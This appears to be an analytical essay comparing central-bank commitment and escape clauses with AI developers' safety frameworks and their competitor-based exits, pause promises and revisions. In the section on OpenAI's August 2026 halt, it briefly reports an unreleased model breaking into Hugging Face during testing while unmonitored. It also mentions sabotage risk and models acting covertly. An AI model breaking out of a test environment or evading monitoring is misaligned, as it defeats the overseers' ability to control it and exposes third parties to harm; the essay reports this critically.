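The more damaging problem is that Chatelain and Ralf's algebra drops the inflation that a successor would choose, which firms that doubt a promise also take into account. That inflation was zero in the earlier example, but Chatelain and Ralf study a lasting shock. A successor who arrives next quarter still faces 80 percent of the shock and will accept some inflation. This expected inflation appears in their Phillips curve and in several lines of their appendix, but not in their solution.

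When credibility is low, this is nearly all the inflation firms should expect. When q is one in ten million, firms are practically certain that a new plan will start next quarter, yet in the published solution they expect almost no inflation, as if the cost shock were about to vanish. That is why a bank with almost no credibility appears to hold inflation to 0.57, lower than the 0.65 under a fully committed bank.

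Restoring the term takes little algebra. Let h be first-quarter inflation under a new plan, per point of cost shock. A successor next quarter would face a shock of ρu_t and so choose inflation of hρu_t. Firms give this a probability of 1 − q, which adds β(1 − q)ρhu_t to today's inflation. The bank therefore faces an effective shock of [1 + β(1 − q)ρh]u_t. By Chatelain and Ralf's own formula, a new plan turns each point of effective shock into μ/(1 − βqρμ) points of inflation, so

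h = [μ/(1 − βqρμ)] × [1 + β(1 − q)ρh]

which simplifies to

h = μ/(1 − βρμ)

As q falls to zero, μ approaches 1/(1 + κε) and h approaches 1/(1 + κε − βρ), which is the formula they give for discretion, so the break disappears. For a one-point shock, the expected loss, including the quarters after a plan has been replaced, is h²/[μ(1 − βρ²)], which has no break either.

| Keeping probability (q) | First-quarter inflation, term left out | First-quarter inflation, term restored | Forecast for next quarter, term restored | Expected loss above full commitment, term restored |
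|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0% |
| 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.20 | 6% |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.45 | 37% |
| 0.1 | 0.58 | 0.98 | 0.74 | 78% |
| One in ten million | 0.57 | 1.03 | 0.82 | 89% |
| 0 | 1.03 | 1.03 | 0.82 | 89% |

Chatelain and Ralf conclude that most of the gains from commitment come at "extremely low levels of credibility". But with the term restored, a q of 0.1 closes only about 13 percent of the gap in expected loss between discretion and full commitment, and a q of 0.5 closes about 59 percent.

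The case of a one-quarter shock supports this diagnosis. The missing term really is zero in that case, and Chatelain and Ralf's formulas give the same first-quarter inflation, 0.57, for a bank with almost no credibility and a bank with none.

One entry in their table of losses looks like a mistake, even on their approach. Compared with full commitment, the loss is 7.4 percent higher at a q of 0.5 and 10.9 percent higher at 0.1, but only 0.03 percent higher at one in ten million. That would make a promise that is almost certain to be broken practically as good as a binding one. The first two figures match a calculation in which nobody ever drops the plan, and the same calculation gives about 11.4 percent at one in ten million. Rounding errors may be the cause, since their equations divide by q. Assuming that nobody drops the plan is also a strange way to measure the loss when nearly every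 plan lasts a single quarter.

The initial inflation jumps in the 2007 version of Schaumburg and Tambalotti's paper, also cited as evidence of a cliff, do not show that one exists. The jump is 4.9 under discretion and 2.5 at the lowest positive credibility shown, but it could shrink gradually between those two points. The 2003 version plots no responses for banks between the discretionary one and one that keeps its plan half the time.

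Himmels and Kirsanova (2012), in *Escaping Expectation Traps*, had already explained why the limit is confusing. A bank with any chance of keeping to its plan has to track its earlier promises, and a purely discretionary bank does not, so the equations for the best policy change abruptly at q = 0. Himmels and Kirsanova proved that the solutions to these equations nonetheless approach the discretionary ones. The old promises still determine what happens if the plan survives, which is where the root of 0.57 applies, but the chance that it survives falls to zero.

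### When a little credibility is not enough

A better argument that some credibility is necessary comes from models in which discretion has several possible outcomes. Himmels and Kirsanova add government debt to the new Keynesian model, with tax rates that rise slightly when debt is high. Debt lets today's policymaker affect her successors and gives firms something to base their expectations on. The model then has three equilibria under discretion.

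In the best equilibrium, the bank meets a cost shock by raising interest rates. Consumption falls and inflation stays fairly low, and the loss is 1.33 times that under full commitment. A second equilibrium is close to this, at 1.39 times. In the worst, firms expect inflation to rise strongly with debt, and the bank loses less by accommodating that expectation than by resisting it. It stimulates consumption, which brings in tax revenue and holds debt down but pushes inflation up further, and the loss rises to 1.83 times. Economists call this outcome an expectation trap because the policy confirms the belief that led to it.

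Commitment can remove the trap, but a small amount is not enough. All three equilibria remain when q is one half. With Himmels and Kirsanova's main parameter values, only the best equilibrium remains once plans last about two years on average, which means a q of about 0.88. They put the general range at two to five years.

Their bad equilibrium also shows that a positive q does not guarantee stable inflation. Suppose q is one half and the same policymaker stays in office for a long time. Firms keep expecting a successor to bring high inflation. The current policymaker can fight this only by holding down consumption, which would let debt grow out of control, so inflation explodes for as long as she stays.

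Other researchers have found similar traps. Hahn (2014) showed that a discretionary bank may have to confirm expectations of large swings in output and inflation, though some discretionary equilibria do better than a common form of commitment. *Multiple equilibria in the absence of commitment* (Blake, Dennis and colleagues, 2025) found several equilibria, some better than others, in an economy where firms build up capital. In models like these, whether a bank needs credibility depends partly on which equilibrium people expect, which the equations alone do not determine.

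### Stable in which sense?

In the plain model with a lasting cost shock, more credibility makes forecasts vary less. After a one-point shock, the forecast for next quarter's inflation rises by 0.82 points under discretion, 0.45 when q is one half and 0.15 under full commitment. The opposite held for a one-quarter shock, where the forecast moved only if firms gave the bank's promise some credence. The benefit requires no minimum level of credibility, but whether there is any benefit depends on how long shocks last.

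Every bank in the table has stable expectations if "stable" means that they return to target. Under discretion, expected inflation shrinks by a fifth each quarter. Under full commitment, inflation instead falls just below target two quarters after the shock, reaches its lowest point two quarters later and then starts to rise back.

Firms can also forecast inflation accurately when the bank has no credibility. Under pure discretion, they expect inflation of 0.82 next quarter, and it is 0.82 if there are no new shocks. Their forecast is wrong whether or not the bank keeps its plan only when credibility is partial. When q is one half, for example, they expect 0.45, but inflation is 0.24 if the bank keeps its plan and 0.65 if it does not.

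All of this assumes that the bank does not want to push output above its normal level, so long-run inflation is zero at any q. Afrouzi and colleagues drop this assumption. Firms in their model have market power and produce too little, so a bank that cannot commit keeps trying to stimulate the economy. Firms foresee this and raise their prices, but at different times, so prices drift apart and the economy uses labour less efficiently, until further stimulus is no longer worthwhile. The economy has a single steady state and a single path leading to it, so there is no spiral even without commitment.

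But the steady state moves. Afrouzi and colleagues consider a small permanent rise in the labour wedge, their term for payroll taxes and other costs of employing people. Changing it from −0.1427 to −0.1423 (a negative wedge is a subsidy) raises long-run inflation from 2 percent a year to 6 percent. Inflation jumps to 6.6 percent at once and takes seven months to come within a quarter of a percentage point of its new long-run level. Households lose the equivalent of about 0.5 percent of their consumption. A central bank committed to 2 percent inflation would prevent nearly all of that loss.

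Those figures are large because long-run inflation barely raises labour's share of income in the model, so it takes a lot of inflation to offset a small change in the wedge. Afrouzi and colleagues acknowledge that other assumptions about how firms set prices could shrink the effect. The usual linear approximation would exaggerate it, with inflation jumping immediately to about 10 percent and staying there.

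After the initial surprise, firms in this economy forecast inflation correctly, and their expectations settle, but far from where they began. If stability means that expectations stay near an announced target when circumstances change, some commitment appears necessary here. How much is unclear, because Afrouzi and colleagues compare a firm inflation target with no commitment at all and do not study promises that might fail.

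In a companion paper, Afrouzi, Halac and colleagues (2024) ask whether central banks have been using their discretion during decades when political pressure to inflate happened to be unusually low. If so, steady expectations in those years are weak evidence that people trusted the banks' promises. Firms may instead have noticed that the banks had little reason to break them.

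## When a promise with exits beats a rigid one

"Full commitment" can mean two things. In Schaumburg and Tambalotti's model, it means following the best contingent plan, which sets a response to every possible shock. People also use the phrase for sticking to a simple rule, such as zero inflation or a fixed exchange rate, whatever happens. A simple rule is much easier to improve on, because sooner or later a shock arrives that it fits badly.

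A real central bank cannot write the full plan, because it would have to list every circumstance in advance and outsiders would have to be able to tell which one had arisen. Otherwise the bank could always claim whichever circumstance suited it. Flood and Isard (1988), in *Monetary Policy Strategies*, favoured combining "a simple verifiable rule with discretion". In the usual version, the bank follows the rule in ordinary times and uses its judgement after unusually large shocks. Flood and Isard added that arguments against particular simple rules lose their force under such a mixture, presumably because most of those arguments concern unusual circumstances, when the bank would no longer be following the rule.

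### An example with five policies

An invented example, simpler than the models in the literature, makes it possible to compare the policies directly. Output y, measured from its normal level, depends on inflation π, on the inflation π^e that people expected and on a shock u:

y = π − π^e + u

There is no shock in nine periods out of ten. The other periods are split evenly between booms, when u is 4, and slumps, when u is −4. People form their expectations before the shock arrives, and the policymaker chooses inflation after seeing it. The loss in each period is

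π² + (y − 1)²

so the policymaker would like zero inflation and output one point above normal. This brings back the temptation to create surprise inflation, which Schaumburg and Tambalotti left out. A policymaker who is free to choose sets inflation at (1 + π^e − u)/2.

| Policy | Inflation, no shock | Inflation in a slump | Inflation in a boom | Expected inflation | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
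| Best contingent plan | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 1.80 |
| Zero inflation, with an exit only after large shocks | 0 | 2.53 | −1.47 | 0.05 | 1.85 |
| Zero inflation, dropped at random 10% of the time | 0 (0.53 if dropped) | 0 (2.53 if dropped) | 0 (−1.47 if dropped) | 0.05 | 2.57 |
| Zero inflation, always | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.60 |
| Discretion | 1 | 3 | −1 | 1 | 2.80 |

Every policy loses at least 1.00, because output cannot be above normal on average if people's expectations are right on average. The contingent plan uses inflation to absorb half of each shock, and shocks add 0.80 to its loss. Discretion handles shocks just as well, but people expect a point of inflation every period, which adds another 1.00. The rigid rule avoids that inflation but lets each boom or slump hit output in full, so it loses 1.60 to shocks.

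The two policies with exits keep the promise of zero inflation equally often, in 90 percent of periods. People also expect the same inflation under both, so their doubts do the same small amount of harm. The difference in total loss comes entirely from when the exits happen. If exits are reserved for large shocks, the loss from shocks is 0.80, the same as under the contingent plan. If exits are random, it is 1.52, because nine out of ten large shocks arrive while the policymaker is still bound to zero inflation, and nine out of ten exits happen when there is no shock. Knowing only that the promise has a 90 percent chance of being kept is therefore not enough to predict whether the loss will be close to the best plan's or the rigid rule's.

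Debortoli and colleagues acknowledge that treating revisions as random events rather than decisions is "clearly a simplification". In this example, the simplification removes nearly all the benefit of being able to leave.

The rigid rule is better than no promise (discretion) only when shocks are small enough. If booms and slumps were 5 points instead of 4, the rigid rule would lose 3.50 and discretion 3.25. The rule with an exit after large shocks would lose only 2.30.

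### Exits that the policymaker can choose

In the cases so far, something has forced the policymaker to keep inflation at zero in normal periods. Without that constraint, the policymaker can choose when to use the exit. Obstfeld (1991) studied this situation in *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses* (journal version 1997). He focused on the European Monetary System, in which governments fixed their exchange rates against one another but could change them under stress.

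In Obstfeld's model, workers and firms set wages one period ahead, based on the exchange rate they expect. The government then sees a shock to employment and can devalue, which raises prices, lowers real wages and creates jobs. It wants more employment than the economy normally provides, so workers have reason to expect devaluations.

Obstfeld began with a binding exit, under which the government must hold the exchange rate unless a shock falls outside a set range. Narrowing that range lets the government deal with more shocks, but it also changes what workers expect in every period, including those in which the rate holds. The best range balances the two effects. However, as he pointed out, a government that nothing can bind can't be held to using the exit only when it should.

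He therefore assumed that leaving carries a fixed political penalty. The penalty has to fall on the policymaker and not on society, like a salary cut that goes back into the government's budget. In principle, the right penalty makes the policymaker leave exactly when a well-written exit would have allowed it.

In the invented example, if people expect the policymaker to leave the promise only after large shocks, leaving reduces the loss by 0.55 in a normal period, 4.34 in a boom and 12.76 in a slump. A personal penalty of 1 for leaving is then enough to protect the promise in normal periods. But the promise can fail if people expect a full point of inflation. Keeping inflation at zero would then push output a point below normal, and leaving would reduce the loss by 2, which is more than the penalty. The policymaker therefore leaves, and inflation is one point, as people expected.

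| Personal cost of leaving | When the policymaker leaves | Expected loss to society |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Always | 2.80 |
| 1 | Only after large shocks, or always, depending on what people expect | 1.85 or 2.80 |
| 3 | Only after large shocks | 1.85 |
| 5 | Only in slumps | 2.22 |
| 15 | Never | 2.60 |

With a penalty of 1, the same promise can lead to nearly the best outcome or to the worst. (A third outcome, in which the policymaker uses the exit in about half of normal periods, is unstable.) Expectations are steady in either case, in that people make the same forecast every period, but nothing about the economy determines which forecast they make.

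A promise that the policymaker breaks once keeping it becomes too damaging is therefore not always worse than one with carefully written exits. The two are equivalent when the policymaker's personal cost of breaking the promise is 3. When that cost is 0.5, the promise is worthless, because keeping it is always damaging enough to justify breaking it.

Obstfeld's own numbers are more alarming. In one of his cases, a single penalty supports three outcomes. He measured losses as the increase in shock volatility that would do equal harm under the best contingent plan. The chances of devaluation in the second and third outcomes below follow from his assumptions about the shocks.

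| Outcome | Chance of devaluation each period | Expected depreciation each period | Equivalent increase in shock volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit, best outcome | 13% | 0.39% | 87% |
| Exit, second outcome | 83% | 3.0% | 240% |
| Exit, third outcome | 99% | 4.4% | 329% |
| Rate fixed for good | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Discretion | 100% | 4.5% | 336% |

A fixed rate with an exit does slightly better than a permanently fixed one if expectations are favourable, and much worse if they are not. In the third outcome, workers expect the government to devalue almost every time, so they ask for wages that make the rate extremely hard to hold.

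The bad outcomes do harm even in periods when the government doesn't devalue. Workers have demanded high wages in case of a devaluation, and if none comes, those wages reduce employment. Forecasts can then be wrong in the same direction for a long time, although they are right on average. Obstfeld thought this probably described Italy, where unemployment in 1989 was 12.0 percent against a European Community average of 9.6, and labour costs rose by 6.3 percent against 2.6. He noted that Italy's large public debt hurt its credibility, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having an exit.

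It is hard to judge how often to expect this trouble. When Obstfeld modelled a government with less reason to surprise workers and less willingness to accommodate their expectations, there was only one outcome, and the right penalty produced it. He estimated that even a government willing to accept three years of 2 percent extra unemployment to cut inflation by one point might be nearly as accommodating as the one in the table. But under a different assumption about how tempted the government was to surprise people, the same behaviour implied that it was much less accommodating.

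A higher penalty can remove the bad outcomes, as it does in the invented example when the penalty rises from 1 to 3. But the useful range in that example is only about 2.2 to 4.3, and society would have to know the economy well to find it. Obstfeld thought real uncertainty about the economy made exits look worse. Policymakers may also refuse to accept a high penalty. Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan (1992), in *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule*, see the penalty for reneging as a key reason policymakers avoid strong commitments.

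### Giving someone else the promise to keep

Lohmann proposed a different arrangement from Flood and Isard's in *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992). The government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does. It leaves her alone in normal times but keeps the option of overriding her at a cost. After an extreme shock, she gives way just enough to avoid being overridden, so the government gets a flexible response without using the override.

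In the invented example, suppose the banker cares only about inflation and overriding her adds 1 to the government's loss. In a slump, she allows inflation of 1.82, which is less than the 2.53 the government would choose but enough to keep it from overriding her. The expected loss is 1.95, slightly more than with the best exit, but the bad outcome disappears. If people expected one point of inflation, she would allow only 0.29 in a normal period, so their expectation would not be fulfilled. She concedes only enough to avoid an override, while a policymaker who can only stay or leave switches to full discretion on leaving.

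The arrangement works only if the person keeping the promise has real power over the decision and anyone who overrides her loses something by doing so. An organisation can easily fail to meet these conditions.

### OpenAI's exit for a rival's release

Karnofsky suggested an escape clause for AI developers who face a less careful rival, and some companies now have provisions of this kind. Anthropic, for example, made some of its 2026 commitments depend on what competitors do. In its *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025), OpenAI promises not to deploy a model with "High" capability, such as the ability to help novices make known biological weapons, until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. For "Critical" capability, the next level up, it also promises safeguards during development.

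OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires in one of these areas if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must judge that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also publicly acknowledge the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim.

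One reasonable argument for such an exit is that OpenAI protects fewer people by withholding dangerous help if anyone can already get it from a rival's model. Like the large shock in the example, the rival's release is a circumstance in which a rigid promise has large drawbacks and does less good. OpenAI also has to confirm that the rival has acted, so it can't use the exit just because it fears falling behind. That should make the exit less prone to Obstfeld's problem than a general exception for competitive pressure.

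But the trigger is broader than OpenAI's announcement suggested. The announcement described a case in which another developer "releases a high-risk system", but the framework also covers a developer that builds such a system without releasing it. In that case outsiders would have to trust OpenAI's confirmation, because they can test released models but usually cannot see unreleased ones.

OpenAI also makes the judgement itself. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a designee decides. The company's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without the group's participation. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. The advisory group resembles Lohmann's banker only loosely, since overriding it carries no set penalty and it cannot hold up a decision. Constantin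 (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI had disbanded the staff team responsible for this work. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team remains.

The conditions on safeguards are also less demanding than they appear. To stay more protective than a rival with almost no safeguards, OpenAI would need only slightly more than none. The condition about overall risk is more demanding, but OpenAI would be judging its own contribution after the rival had raised the risk. If several companies reasoned this way, the least careful one could lead all the others to relax their safeguards.

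If OpenAI used the exit, it would mainly face the embarrassment of announcing it, since the framework contains no penalty, though laws may add some. The savings could be substantial. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring it introduced in 2026 would require roughly 20 percent of the computing power used to run the models it monitors. Critics objected to the clause as soon as it appeared, Fortune (2025) reported.

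OpenAI can also take rivals into account less visibly. Whenever its advisory group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including how well other companies protect models of similar capability. This could lead the group to accept weaker safeguards without invoking the rival clause or meeting its conditions. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments, but may redact or summarise it.

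### A halt that the company can end

The framework also contains a firmer promise. If a model reaches Critical capability, OpenAI is to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security standards for that level. OpenAI therefore writes the standards that allow it to resume. This is partly sensible, because the purpose of the halt is to get adequate safeguards ready. But outsiders cannot easily tell whether the new standards reflect the danger or the launch schedule.

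OpenAI faced this situation in August 2026. On the 7th it determined that Astra, a model in development, might have Critical cyber capabilities. Separately, one of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards good results, on its latest models meant for release. The company's largest planned run of this kind was still on hold. OpenAI had also stopped a significant number of Astra's workloads until it could move them to more secure systems, but some Astra training already met the new requirements and could continue.

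OpenAI says it accepted great cost and delay in doing this, and it did not cite a rival's release as a reason to do less. The promise clearly constrained OpenAI somewhat, but OpenAI did not stop completely, and it chose the conditions for restarting.

A company can also miss when its promise should apply. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI had underestimated the model that escaped and so was not monitoring it. An exit or halt that depends on a model's capabilities is only as reliable as the company's measurement of them.

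The 2025 text remained in use while OpenAI worked on changes. In May, OpenAI (2026) still called it the foundation of its approach, and on 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* used it to designate Astra as the company's first Critical model. Four weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* reported that the company was still working on a framework to codify its newer practices.

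### Google DeepMind's comparison with other models

In version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (17 April 2026), Google DeepMind treats other companies' models as one consideration in its ordinary decisions about acceptable risk. The framework has no separate clause for a rival's release. Version 3.1 was still the latest on the company's list in July.

When one of its models could substantially help someone cause severe harm, for instance through a cyberattack, Google considers the capabilities and safeguards of other publicly available models. If those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, it reasons that releasing its own probably adds little risk. Google may also accept weaker protection against theft of a model's weights than it recommends if it judges the protection adequate, for example because it matches what others apply to similar models. OpenAI's rival clause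 is stricter because it requires OpenAI to remain more protective than the other company.

Google treats models that speed up AI research somewhat differently. It leaves rivals' models out of the considerations it lists for deployment safeguards, but still allows comparison with them when setting security. If a model could fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI, Google recommends the fourth level on a security scale from the research organisation RAND, and says the whole field must take this on. It argues more generally that some safeguards protect society only if all the relevant companies adopt them. This is plausible for theft, since a thief can target the company that guards a comparable model least well. It also means Google's recommendation is weakest when other companies are careless.

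Google leaves the decision to "the appropriate governance function" and doesn't name the people or committee involved. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, judged it an improvement overall but criticised its thin governance section and reliance on internal judgement. Outsiders could test whether other public models are as capable as Google's, but it would be much harder for them to check how well other companies guard their weights, and Google may not know either.

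Google can rely on these comparisons without making a public announcement. It aims to inform governments if a model at a critical level poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. But it might well decide that this does not apply if it has concluded that its model adds little risk because similar models are already available.

OpenAI would at least have to say publicly that it was using its rival clause, so outsiders could count how often it did. Google's framework lets it accept weaker safeguards because of other companies' models. Since doing so doesn't count as breaking its promise, nobody could work out how often Google keeps that promise.

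## Anthropic's pause commitment, from 2023 to its replacement in 2026

In September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause whenever its safeguards fell behind its models, almost regardless of what other companies did. It withdrew that promise in February 2026, and the only delays it still promises depend on what its competitors do.

### The first version

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy set out in detail the safeguards for ASL-2 and ASL-3, its second and third AI Safety Levels, which the company could probably manage. It left ASL-4 and above largely undefined. Some of the later safeguards, such as stopping hostile governments from misusing a model, looked difficult or impossible for one company. Anthropic hoped that by the time it needed them, the dangers would be clear enough for governments to help. The promise was therefore vaguest about the safeguards Anthropic probably couldn't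 manage alone.

The promise also had an exception. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, quotes a footnote that allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if "a clearly bad actor" was scaling up so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent and AI could help to prevent it. A rival with a somewhat weaker safety framework would hardly have qualified.

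### More judgement and a wider exit

In version 2.0, dated 15 October 2024, Anthropic kept the promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, but gave itself more room to decide when the promise applied.

Under the first version, Anthropic ran tests it had specified in advance. If a model could survive and copy itself without human help, stricter safeguards followed automatically. Under the second, staff had to argue that a model was still far enough from a threshold, and signs of autonomy led only to further testing and faster preparation. Requiring an argument has some merit, since a fixed list of tests can miss a danger nobody thought of, but a company can't easily explain away the result of a fixed test.

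The exit also widened. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer was on track to imminently pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have to put significant effort into persuading the American government to regulate. Ordinary competition could trigger this exit, and Anthropic, unlike OpenAI under its own clause, did not have to wait until the rival had the dangerous system.

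At the same time, Anthropic admitted that it had fallen short of its own rules in small ways during the first year. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late and left basic techniques out of some tests. In one area, it had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold safety margin the policy required. The new version allowed six months between evaluations instead of three and no longer fixed the size of the margin. Anthropic judged that the lapses had posed minimal risk, which is plausible for the three-day delay. Still, it had responded to some missed rules by relaxing them, and one lesson it drew was that its policies needed more flexibility.

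### A footnote in May 2025

Anthropic next changed the safeguards on 14 May 2025, shortly before it activated ASL-3 for the first time. The ASL-3 security standard covers theft of a model's weights, and a footnote listed the attackers the standard did not have to stop. The footnote had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", roughly, very capable employees under a government's control. Anthropic extended the exclusion to all state-compromised insiders and to sophisticated insiders acting on their own.

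Anthropic called the revision minor. It justified the change by saying that the danger behind the ASL-3 weapons threshold was large numbers of people getting a model without working safeguards. It thought this was more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the safeguards than through theft, which few employees could carry out anyway. For the threshold on automated AI research, it was mainly worried about sabotage by the AI system itself, which does not require anyone to steal the model.

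These are respectable reasons, although one leaked copy could also give many people access to a model without safeguards. The timing is more troubling, because Anthropic narrowed the standard just before it first had to meet it. Outsiders cannot tell whether the company could have met the old standard. If it couldn't, the promise to pause would have applied.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still opened with that promise, describing the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable.

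### The rewrite of February 2026

By early 2026 Anthropic's models were close to another threshold, AI R&D-4, which a model would reach if it could do all the work of an entry-level researcher working remotely at the company. Anthropic would then have to write an "affirmative case" that identified the most pressing risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explained how the company had reduced them. On 10 February Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold, but added that ruling it out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than the company would like. Anthropic still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised some months earlier.

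Two weeks later, on 24 February, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic removed AI R&D-4 and the promise to write an affirmative case. The remaining threshold was Anthropic's working definition of the next one up, a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic also removed the general promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

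Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) sets out the company's own plans alongside recommendations for the whole industry, and the recommendations are noticeably stricter. For a model that could help an expert team develop new biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that developers have enough security to hold off even well-resourced attackers, which probably means the fourth level on RAND's security scale. Anthropic itself promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to more kinds of use, and policy recommendations on detecting and responding to such weapons. Williams and Freund stress that Anthropic has not lowered any safeguard already in place, but they also say it is unclear whether the company would pause if it failed to meet even the promises it still makes regardless of competitors.

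Two new documents were meant to make up for the loss. One, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists what Anthropic intends to do on security, safeguards, alignment and policy. These are "not hard commitments but rather public goals", and the company grades itself on them. Anthropic says it will try not to weaken a goal simply because it can't reach it.

Claude has filters that stop it from helping with chemical and biological weapons. One of Anthropic's goals was to become at least as good at getting around them as all the outsiders it pays to find such flaws. It set a deadline of 1 January 2027 and said it had "moderate confidence". Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records the goal as completed on 6 October 2026. Finishing early is to the company's credit, but because it chooses goals that it expects to reach, this is weak evidence of how it would treat a goal that turned out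 to be ruinously expensive.

The other new document is the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. It covers all the company's public models and the riskier internal ones, and must explain why the benefits justify the risks. The August edition, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), includes a section on how its argument about misaligned models could be wrong, for instance because the models are better at acting covertly than the company believes.

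Anthropic may go ahead partly on the grounds that other companies' models create much of the danger anyway. If it relies heavily on that argument, the report must be approved by both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board. Anthropic must also describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Outside review is required only if a report covers a model that crosses the threshold for automating AI research and the report omits so much that an outside researcher could not judge its conclusions. The reviewer can publish criticism, but Anthropic still decides whether to go ahead.

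### When Anthropic still promises to wait

An appendix to version 3.0 contains what is left of the pause commitment and covers three situations. In the table, "highly capable" means that a model crosses the threshold for automating AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Does it promise to delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, if needed, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
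| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, if needed, until it has caught up |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match or exceed it | Not necessarily |

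Suppose instead that several companies are level with one another and one of them is careless. Anthropic then has no lead, and not all of its competitors have strong safeguards, so it has not promised to delay anything. People worried about AI safety fear this kind of race most, and by Anthropic's argument it is also where pausing alone would achieve the least.

The second promise can easily fail to apply, because the evidence has to cover every relevant competitor. If Anthropic has an independent 80 percent chance of getting strong evidence about each one, its chance of getting it about all of them is 41 percent with four competitors and 17 percent with eight.

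Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of these situations has arisen, and says it will then use its best judgement. Under version 2.0, the promise to pause held unless Anthropic could point to a careless rival. Now the promise to delay takes effect only once Anthropic has good evidence that its rivals are careful or far behind. Williams and Freund describe this as a change of baseline. It also means that a lack of evidence about rivals now favours carrying on, where it used to favour caution.

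Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, saw these promises as a signal of Anthropic's intentions. He thought they were too modest to solve the coordination problem and expected them to do little good or harm. He also thought it was very hard for Anthropic to know how well its competitors protect their models, or even how capable their unreleased models are.

### Four revisions by July

Anthropic revised the new policy four times in its first five months. In version 3.1, on 2 April, it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, and noted that this had also been true under version 3.0. Any company is free to pause, but the first policy had mattered because Anthropic gave up some of its freedom not to. Anthropic now goes slightly further, writing in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer, even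 outside the three situations.

Version 3.2, on 29 April, gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In version 3.3, on 26 May, Anthropic rewrote the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. Previously, a model met the threshold if it could significantly help a capable team make something far worse than COVID-19. The new threshold is harder to meet in that the model must be able to stand in for one of the world's few leading specialists, but easier in that a weapon about as harmful as COVID-19 is enough.

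Anthropic had the most trouble with the threshold for automating AI research. In version 3.1 it explained that "doubling the rate of progress" referred to progress in what AI systems can do. Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough, because that need not double progress. In version 3.4, on 8 July, Anthropic decided that the threshold would not be met if AI tools greatly sped up research but other things slowed it down, leaving the overall rate of progress unchanged. A model also reaches the threshold if it can replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.

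Version 3.4 also reduced the number of employees entitled to see fully unredacted Risk Reports. Previously, all staff with regular clearance could see them; now at least 200 employees must have access. Anthropic cited its growth and the sensitivity of some of the information. However, it must now disclose that it has made cuts in the public version.

Version 3.4 appears to be the latest. Anthropic updated the Roadmap on 19 October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reported that the company now plans a policy framework on how fast AI research should go.

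Even after these redefinitions, Anthropic concluded that it had reached the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a stock market filing of 10 November in which the company based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold by itself. The finding may still satisfy half of the first condition in the table, because that condition covers models that Anthropic will develop imminently. The other half requires clear evidence that no competitor is close.

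### Why Anthropic says it gave up the promise

Anthropic's main argument is that if one company stopped and the others didn't, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the company that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. In version 3.0, Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic had also expected that there would be a clear moment when a model crossed a threshold, which it could present to governments and other companies as proof of danger. Instead, its models passed quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer call the risk low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results too, and stronger models are released before such studies finish. Meanwhile, the American government had become more interested in competitiveness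 than in safety.

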